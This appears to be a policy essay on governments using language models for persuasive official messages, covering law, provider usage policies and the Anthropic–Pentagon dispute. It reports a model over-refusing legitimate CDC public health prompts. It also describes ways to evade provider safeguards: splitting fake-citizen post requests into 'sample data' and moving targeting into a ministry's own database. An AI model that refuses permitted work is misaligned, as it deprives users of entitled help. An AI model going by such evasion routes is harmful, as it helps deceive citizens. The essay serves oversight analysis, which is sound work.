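The German ruling of 1977 followed a federal election in which the governing coalition advertised its achievements at public expense. The opposition Christian Democrats sued and won. The court said the government could explain its current and future policy, unpopular measures and the content of laws, but could not take sides in the campaign, according to Bundestag research services (2006).

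It also set criteria for telling the two apart. As Bundestag research services (2014) explain, the government must stay within its constitutional responsibilities. Its publications mustn't promote the governing parties or disparage their rivals, and their advertising style mustn't crowd out the information. The government must be more restrained as an election approaches and stop publicising its record in the final phase, though it can still issue health warnings, for example.

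The German Federal Constitutional Court (2018) held that governments must stay neutral toward political parties between election campaigns too. The case arose after an education minister used her ministry's website to attack a demonstration by the AfD, a right-wing opposition party. A ministry may answer criticism with facts, but it may not respond with attacks of its own.

These criteria suit brochures, because a judge can look at the layout, the date and the print run. A chatbot has no print run, and its output grows before an election without any decision by the ministry, because people ask it more political questions. Each answer can be sober and accurate while the answers as a whole favour the government, for instance if they always mention the benefits of a pension reform but give the costs only to people who ask.

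Britain relies more on professional rules. Government communications must be "objective and explanatory, not biased or polemical", relevant to the government's responsibilities, and not open to misrepresentation as party political. Officials apply these rules to a message before it goes out, but with a chatbot they would have to apply them to its instructions and to samples of its output.

British law is stricter about referendums. Under section 125 of the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000, ministers and publicly funded bodies may not publish material on the issues in the last 28 days before the vote. The ban exempts material supplied in response to "specific requests for information". Parliament presumably had in mind someone who writes in for a document, but read literally, the exception could also cover a government chatbot that argues with voters until polling day,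 as long as each voter has asked it for specific information.

### The harm threshold in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025 and is the only one of these rules written for AI. It bans a system when four things are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
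3. The person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, another person or a group.

A ministry can break the rule without meaning to manipulate anyone, because the effect is enough. The article's next paragraph similarly bans exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

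Most political influence escapes the ban because it does not meet the harm threshold. If a ministry secretly instructed its chatbot to argue for a basic income, that would probably count as a deceptive technique. But the hidden hints that Velez and colleagues tested had almost no effect on opinions, so they would hardly amount to a material distortion. Even if some people changed their vote, a regulator would have to identify who suffered significant harm from it. The Commission's guidelines on the ban list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and a changed vote is not one of them.

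Financial harm is easier to prove. If a council's system learns to frighten people into paying bills they don't owe, someone who then can't pay the rent has a strong case, but someone who loses £40 probably doesn't. People who never learn of the mistake won't complain. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it might not cover an operation like the one Canada's armed forces planned in 2020.

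### The Canadian military's pandemic campaign

In April 2020, the command that runs Canada's military operations drew up an information campaign aimed at Canadians, as troops prepared to help in care homes during the first wave of Covid-19. Officers wanted to prevent civil disobedience and reinforce the government's messages about the pandemic, using techniques like those Canadian forces had used on the population in Afghanistan. The plan referred to "shaping" and "exploiting" information.

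The cabinet had neither requested nor approved the plan. Under the military's own doctrine, information operations were for use against adversaries and had little application at home. Some advisers to General Jonathan Vance, the chief of the defence staff, questioned whether the plan was legal and ethical, and he shut it down within weeks. It is unclear how much of it reached the public.

Vance then asked a retired major-general, Daniel Gosselin, to find out how the plan had got so far. Gosselin concluded that the commanders thought they didn't need anyone's permission, and that staff saw the pandemic as a "unique opportunity" to try out the techniques. The public learned of the plan from the Ottawa Citizen, which reported on it in July 2020 and later obtained Gosselin's report through an access-to-information request.

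Much of what the officers wanted people to do, such as following health advice, was sensible. They were wrong to treat citizens as a population to manage instead of people to convince, and they had no authority to do so. The plan became public because it needed many people, some of whom objected, and because it left documents that a journalist could request. An officer with a language model could draft and vary such messages alone, leaving far fewer colleagues in a position to object. The prompts would be evidence only if the system kept them and someone outside had a right to see them.

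### A test with six conditions

Each of these rules catches something that the others miss, and together they suggest six conditions for a persuasive official message:

- **Open sender:** readers can see that the government is the source. GAO's covert category rests on this.
- **True content:** the facts are right, and nothing is missing that would change the reader's decision.
- **Examinable reasons:** the message gives or links to reasons that the reader could check and reject, as Klenk's account suggests.
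- **No targeting of weaknesses:** the sender doesn't choose the wording or timing because this person is frightened, lonely or in debt. This comes from Susser and colleagues and from Article 5.
- **No partisan gain:** the message isn't designed to help a party or candidate.
- **Inspectable record:** outsiders can find out which messages went to which kinds of people, and why. The Canadian case shows what this is worth.

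A message that fails one condition shouldn't go out until someone has fixed the fault, even if it meets the others. The table applies the test to four cases.

| Condition | Tailored tax reminder | Altered arrest photograph | Referendum chatbot | Replies tuned to public mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sender | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| True content | Met if the fine and deadline are real | Failed | Depends on omissions | Usually met |
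| Examinable reasons | Met | Failed | Met if answers link to sources | Met only if replies add facts |
| No targeting of weaknesses | Depends on why the reader got this version | No sign of targeting | Met unless it adapts to the user's fears | Depends on whether it profiles individuals |
| No partisan gain | Met | Probably failed | Doubtful if ministers back one side | Depends on what the ministry measures |
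| Inspectable record | Met if the office keeps every version | Met, because the original was public | Met if outsiders can test it and see its instructions | Rarely met |

The arrest photograph is the easiest case because the test depends on truth and the tears were fake. The White House posted the image openly under its own name, with text attacking the woman's politics. American propaganda law might still allow the post, since it wasn't covert in GAO's sense and announcing a federal arrest has some connection to an official function.

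A reminder with the taxpayer's name, the amount due and the real fine for paying late is also a simple case. The case is harder if the office's software finds that a taxpayer paid last year after a warning about court, and sends him the same warning again. Court action is a real consequence and a good reason to pay, but the software picked the warning because it works on him, and perhaps it works because he is easily frightened.

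A government office could ask whether it would be willing to print the reasons for a letter's wording and timing on the letter itself. "We mention court because your payment is 60 days late" would be acceptable. "We mention court because you tend to panic" would not be, and neither would timing the message for the evenings when the recipient is most anxious.

### Referendum questions and the public mood

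An official chatbot that answers referendum questions can favour one side even if each answer is accurate. Suppose voters ask what joining the EU would cost. The chatbot gives the correct membership fee and also mentions the farm subsidies the country would receive. When they ask about the benefits, it lists them without mentioning the fee. A single answer wouldn't reveal the bias, so an auditor would have to ask the same questions in wordings that favour each side and compare the extra information the chatbot includes.

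The condition on partisan gain also fits referendums badly, because parties often split and a government may openly campaign for one answer. A leaflet arguing for the government's position is legitimate advocacy if it is honest and the law allows it. The same arguments from a chatbot presented as a source of neutral information would mislead people about the kind of service they are using. A ministry could run separately named services for advocacy and information, or have an independent body provide the information, as Iceland did when its foreign ministry paid for a referendum service run by a university.

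When governments monitor the public's mood and adjust their replies to it, the replies range from useful to deceptive. If night staff are angry about hospital parking charges, telling them that they can park free is useful. Renaming the charge a "contribution" is deceptive because it gives them no new information to examine.

What the ministry measures also matters. In 2005 GAO examined a media analysis that the Education Department had paid for. The analysis rated, among other things, whether news coverage portrayed "the GOP", the Republican Party, as committed to education, and GAO treated this part as purely partisan. The department's job includes checking whether parents understand a school programme, but not whether they like the governing party. A language model can check both in one pass over the same posts, so an outsider would need to see its instructions to know which the ministry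 had requested.

Tone is the least clear case. The rewritten replies that Zhang and Nie tested raised trust in government, probably through their tone. On a strict reading of Klenk's account, warmth chosen to raise trust is manipulative. That seems too harsh, since people don't want officials to be rude. But if a council cuts a tenant's housing support by mistake, and the warmth of its letter makes her less likely to appeal, that warmth could cost her money.

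The council can't tell which effect the letter had by reading it. It could send plain and warm versions at random and count successful appeals per 1,000 letters. If the warm version leads to fewer successful appeals at the same error rate, the council should stop using it.

### Would the test forbid ordinary campaigns?

A critic could object that no real campaign meets these conditions. Anti-smoking adverts frighten people, "Don't drink and drive" contains no argument, and any popular policy helps the party in power.

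A frightening picture of a diseased lung passes if the disease is real and smoking causes it, because the fear is then based on a real reason. A slogan passes if people can easily find the reasons behind it, even if it doesn't contain the whole argument. The condition on partisan gain doesn't rule out every political benefit. After the US health-care law passed in 2010, the health department ran television adverts about it with the actor Andy Griffith. GAO concluded that they were not purely partisan, although the law was the president's main achievement and bitterly disputed. The 2026 adverts differ because, as their opponents argued in court, they didn't try to help viewers benefit from any government programme.

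Automatic pension enrolment is harder to judge. It works partly because people don't get round to opting out, which is a weakness in how they decide. A government could defend it by telling people plainly that it has enrolled them and why, and by making it easy to leave. Someone who accepts Klenk's account without exceptions might still object, and the test doesn't resolve that disagreement.

A more practical worry is that honest governments will lose to opponents who lie about vaccines. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that honesty is only a small disadvantage, because made-up information and personal tailoring did little to make their chatbots more persuasive. Keeping a record of every version mainly takes storage and staff time, and some officials will dislike the scrutiny.

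## What model providers allow governments to do

No law enforces all six conditions for a persuasive official message, but the company that supplies the language model can enforce some of them. It can ban a use in its rules, train the model to refuse, or stop selling to the government. When Anthropic insisted on two limits on how its models could be used in 2026, the US Defense Department blacklisted the company, and the courts have not yet settled whether that was legal.

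### Six levers and how they weaken

Suppose a ministry asks a model to write 500 social media posts from invented citizens praising a pension reform. The provider's usage policy, which sets rules for what customers may do with the model, probably bans this, though a negotiated contract can tighten or relax those rules. The model may refuse because it was trained to decline such requests. A misuse classifier, a separate program that scores requests and answers for signs of prohibited use, may flag the posts. Staff can then review the account, and the company can end the ministry's access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also lists milder penalties, such as a warning or slower access.

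An official could get around the refusal by requesting one post at a time and calling each one sample data. The 500 similar requests would stand out only to someone who could see them all, and how much the provider sees depends on how the ministry accesses the model.

| Lever | Provider's own service | Cloud reseller | Classified network | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Applies in full | Applies, usually through the reseller's terms | Often a special version | Only the licence, if it sets limits |
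| Contract | With the provider | Often with the reseller | Often with a defence contractor | Often none |
| Refusals | Work | Work | Work, but may differ from the public model's | The user can train them away |
| Misuse classifiers | The provider runs them | The provider or the reseller runs them | May run without reporting to the provider | Run only if the agency installs them |
| Account review | Provider's staff | Split between two companies | None by the provider | None |
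| Termination | Quick | Needs the reseller's help | The provider can withhold new models only | Impossible |

Anthropic's policy explicitly covers customers who use Claude through cloud companies and authorised resellers. But the cloud company holds the account and may do its own checks. For example, Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* describes how Google looks for violations among customers who use generative AI through its cloud. A cloud company may therefore see an agency break a rule that the model provider wrote.

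The best evidence on classified networks is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes Claude Gov, the versions of Claude for national security users. Anthropic can't read the Defense Department's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic never sees the scores. The court called the limits on use "purely contractual".

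A government that downloads a model may have no contract with its provider. DeepSeek released R1, which many Chinese local governments use, under a licence with almost no limits on use. Any restrictions on how those governments use it come from Chinese regulators.

Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Public health staff have to write about dangerous germs, and a model may refuse to help them if it can't distinguish them from people who want to use germs to cause harm. According to the court, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

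### What the published policies allow

The table compares four companies' rules on the tasks that governments use models for. Anthropic's rules are from a November 2026 copy. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* date from October 2025 and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* from December 2024. Meta's rules came with Llama 4, a model it released for download in April 2025.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta (Llama 4) |
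|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service chatbots | Must disclose that they are AI; a qualified person must review individual tax or legal advice | No tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional | No false claims of expertise meant to deceive | Must not pass output off as human |
| Decisions and letters about one person | Benefit decisions need qualified review and disclosure | No "automation of high-stakes decisions" without human review | No harmful automated decisions without human supervision | No discrimination in essential services |
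| Open political persuasion | Allowed if truthful and not manipulative | No "political campaigning, lobbying" | Allowed unless it misleads | Allowed unless it is disinformation |
| Covert influence | No fake personas or hidden sponsors | No deceit, impersonation or election interference | No impersonation meant to deceive | No disinformation or fake engagement |
| Monitoring citizens | No tracking of individuals without consent; aggregate analysis allowed | No social scoring; national security use needs approval | No tracking without consent | No collecting of sensitive data without a legal right |

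The row on national security use relies on a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

All four companies ban covert influence, but their rules on open persuasion differ. A ministry that wants an honest, signed leaflet for one side of a referendum could probably write it with Claude, while OpenAI could treat it as banned political campaigning. Anthropic relaxed a similar blanket ban in September 2025 because, according to its *Usage policy update* (2025), the ban had also blocked policy research and civic education. Anthropic also promised in the update to prohibit voter targeting, but its November 2026 policy has no explicit clause on it.

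The newer policy does ban products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to impair people's decisions. This resembles the ban in the EU AI Act but does not require a minimum level of harm, so it would also cover a ministry that secretly told its chatbot to argue for a basic income.

Anthropic distinguishes between making a decision and writing the letter that communicates it. If Claude recommends cutting someone's benefit, a qualified person with the power to change the recommendation must review it, and the agency must tell the recipient that AI was involved. EU law will require such notice only from December 2027. Anthropic's requirements don't apply if an official has already decided and Claude only drafts the letter. An agency may also grant a benefit in full without human review, but not a reduced amount.

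The same policy fits Britain's GOV.UK Chat, which runs on Claude, less well. It requires a qualified person to review any output "advising an individual on their own taxes" before that individual receives it. General information that isn't applied to the person's circumstances is exempt. GOV.UK Chat makes roughly the same distinction when it checks its drafts for personal advice. Yet it told the pensioner who asked about the heating payment that there was nothing to repay, and no official saw that answer first. Read literally, the clause would forbid much of what makes a tax chatbot useful, but Britain's contract may set different terms, and Anthropic may interpret the clause loosely.

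Providers differ in how much they let governments decide what monitoring is allowed. Meta's policy lets a ministry collect sensitive data wherever the law gives it the right, so a government can authorise its own collection. Anthropic's bans identifying content to censor for a government, even where the law allows it. It also bans software that infers people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and unlike the EU rule, this ban isn't limited to faces and voices. An agency could use Claude to count angry callers, because aggregate analysis is exempt, but not to record which callers were angry.

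### Terms written for one government

A provider's published policy may not be the one that applies to a particular ministry. For a government customer, Anthropic may "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. An older Anthropic help page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, gives the example of foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected agencies, and keeps the bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations.

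Anthropic weighs whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, what safeguards exist, how willing the agency is to keep talking to the company, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency faces. Suppliers don't usually judge a customer's oversight, because two ministries with identical requests can then get different answers.

The help page was incomplete. According to the California court, the terms for the Defense Department's suppliers in January 2026 also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic may not consider a lawful military operation "malicious", but a reader of the page was unlikely to guess that it was allowed. Outsiders rarely see such contracts. The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon,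 Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

Anthropic's help page suggests that a special contract couldn't lift the ban on fake personas, at least for disinformation campaigns. The current policy sets only a general standard, which Anthropic itself applies.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses".

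Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usage restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI makes surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to address.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. The two threats are inconsistent, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

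Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the department, had emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

The disputed uses did not involve writing to citizens, but the ban also affected agencies that do a great deal of it. The health department announced that it was disabling Claude, the Treasury stopped using it, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. An agency that drafts letters with one company's model can lose that model because of another department's dispute over weapons.

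Hegseth had made the designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause one designation, in an order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the other. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no proper chance to respond. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

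On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation it was reviewing by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for considering Claude a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

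Judge Lin had found that Anthropic can't shut down a deployed model. But a model can refuse a request because of its training, without the provider having remote access, so the appeals court's worry has some basis. The same worry applies to every provider. In the San Francisco case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the department tests each model before using it.

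On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing.

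The department didn't wait for the courts, and in September it expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Hegseth had told Anthropic that none of its many rivals had ever raised such concerns. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, in which it accepted "all lawful purposes". It later added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. In an internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".

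The two companies limit surveillance in similar terms, but OpenAI's limit depends on intent. A department that collects Americans' messages while looking for something else could say it did so unintentionally. Neither company can easily check compliance, so the difference would matter mainly in legal disputes after a leak.

### Conditions that governments set

Hegseth's order applies to any department contract for AI services, so it covers a chatbot for soldiers' families as well as software for drones. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for civilian agencies, proposed a clause that would give the government similar rights to use AI for any lawful purpose. If the clause applied to a benefits agency's contract, the provider couldn't use its own policy to stop the agency from tailoring messages to people's fears, as long as the law allowed it.

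The US government also sets conditions on what models write. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Those requirements are reasonable for an official chatbot, but the buyer decides what counts as neutral. America.gov's chatbot contradicted the president on its first day and stopped answering some political questions the next day.

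California, unlike the federal government, asks vendors for more limits. Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-5-26, signed in March 2026, tells state officials to develop certifications in which AI companies explain their safeguards against harms such as illegal content, biased models and civil rights violations. It also lets the state review federal supply-chain designations, so a company that the federal government has designated a risk could still sell to California. A provider that sells to both governments may have to promise California safeguards that the federal government wants it to drop.

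Certifications also have a weakness, because a company can truthfully describe its classifiers and account reviews even if neither works on the channel through which the government gets the model.

### One rule, fitted terms or any lawful use

In the simplest arrangement, **one rule applies to all customers**. Citizens can then read the limits on their own government, and the provider doesn't have to decide which governments deserve trust. Relaxing the rule for a government would also be riskier than relaxing it for a shop, because a ministry that invents 500 satisfied citizens can use them to justify a law. But a single rule may not suit every customer, as the public health agency's refused prompts show.

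Anthropic prefers terms that fit an agency's legal authority. A tax office may send a demand for money that would look like extortion from a stranger, and an intelligence service may lawfully read foreign messages. But a censor's office has legal authority to censor, so Anthropic also considers democratic oversight and keeps some bans in place for everyone. This means that a company judges governments, mostly in private, and has a commercial interest in the judgment.

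The Pentagon wants to be able to put models to any lawful use. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a company can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Companies also change their rules without asking anyone, as Anthropic did with campaign content in 2025. People who rely on an official chatbot shouldn't lose it because its provider changed its terms.

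The objection that a private firm shouldn't overrule an elected government is strong when the firm interferes with a service already running, but weaker when the firm refuses to sell. An advertising agency doesn't overrule a minister by turning down a campaign. Judge Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its vendor, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another one. Thayer himself accepts that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business".

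Both sides accept that a company may refuse before it signs a contract. They disagree about what it may insist on afterwards, and about whether the state may punish a refusal. The right to refuse does little to protect a company if the government can respond by cutting it off from every other agency and contractor. Refusals give companies more power over the state if all the capable providers adopt the same ban, or if an agency would need a year to switch providers.

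Supporters of provider limits also argue that the law lags behind the technology. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, told the appeals court how much data the Defense Department and other agencies already collect, and why AI tools make that more dangerous. The law may lag on persuasion too. A chatbot that gives only accurate facts for one side of a debate could be lawful under both American propaganda rules and the EU's ban on manipulation. If providers allowed "any lawful use," only the judgment of the officials running such a chatbot would limit how they used it.

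But slow lawmaking doesn't show that companies should set the limits themselves. A legislature can require a public hearing and explain its choice, which a provider's policy team normally doesn't do. The case for provider limits is strongest where a ban would barely restrict honest governments. For example, a benefits office doesn't need fake citizens to explain a benefit. Bans on surveillance and weapons uses are harder to justify, because governments can name legitimate tasks that a broad ban would also block.

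For official communication, it seems most defensible for a provider to tailor its terms to the government while keeping a core of fixed, public rules. The provider could relax its rules on subjects such as disease or weapons, where staff have a reason to ask, but not its rules against deceiving the public. It would state the core rules before the contract begins and give notice before cutting off a service that citizens depend on, unless the service is doing harm.

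### A policy for state communication

Such a core could have six clauses. A provider can publish them, but whether it can detect a breach is a separate matter.

| Clause | Possible wording | Could the provider detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Named sender | Every message names the public body responsible for it. | Rarely, because the agency adds the name after the model has written the text |
| Disclosure | Chatbots identify themselves as AI, and an agency tells people on request whether AI drafted their letter. | Yes for a public chatbot, by trying it; no for letters |
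| No fake personas | The agency does not publish text as the words of invented citizens, experts or news outlets. | Sometimes, from many similar requests on one account |
| No profiling for persuasion | The agency does not use personal data to choose the argument, tone or timing most likely to sway someone. | Only if the personal data or the instruction appears in the prompt |
| Aggregate monitoring only | The agency counts opinions and does not list the people who hold them. | Partly, if account names arrive with the posts |
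| Logs open to an auditor | The agency keeps its prompts, instructions and sent versions, and an independent auditor may read them. | Only by asking the auditor |

The clauses need careful wording because legitimate work can resemble each breach. Officials may test a letter by asking a model to play hundreds of invented readers, so the third clause allows generating those readers' words but bans publishing them. The fourth must let a tax office tell people how much they owe, and let a health ministry give carers and builders different instructions. The fifth needs an exception for people in danger, because Britain's benefits department scans letters for signs of suicidal thoughts to find the writers.

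These resemblances also make automatic detection hard. If agencies send a million requests and 100 of them break the rules, a classifier that catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests produces 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is correct. To find the 90, the provider's staff would have to read citizens' letters and officials' drafts, which is a privacy problem. Many governments would refuse to allow this, and some choose a classified or downloadable model partly to prevent it.

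A determined ministry can also evade a provider's rules by splitting the work so that no single request looks wrong. For example, it could have Claude write five honest versions of a payment reminder, one of which warns of court action. Its own software could then use each taxpayer's history to send the court version to the people who panic most easily. The provider would see five acceptable letters but not the targeting, which happens in a database it can't access. A ministry can hide monitoring in the same way, by removing the account names from posts, having the model label each post, and matching the labels to the names afterwards.

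Providers can detect breaches most easily when the output is public. Anyone can ask a chatbot whether it is human, and a company that watermarks its images can search for the watermarks online without reading any prompts. Such a search would have helped only a little with the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, because Google's detector returned two different results for it.

The last clause matters most because it doesn't depend on what the provider can see. An auditor with the agency's logs could compare the instructions, versions and recipient list to find the targeted reminders that the provider would miss. The auditor would need to be independent of the ministry and, for classified work, have a security clearance. The logs would also have to be hard to edit.

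A provider could make such an audit a condition of sale, and agency staff couldn't avoid it by rewording a prompt. But the provider couldn't impose this condition on an agency that downloads a model under a permissive licence. In that case, only the government itself, a legislature or a court could require the logs.
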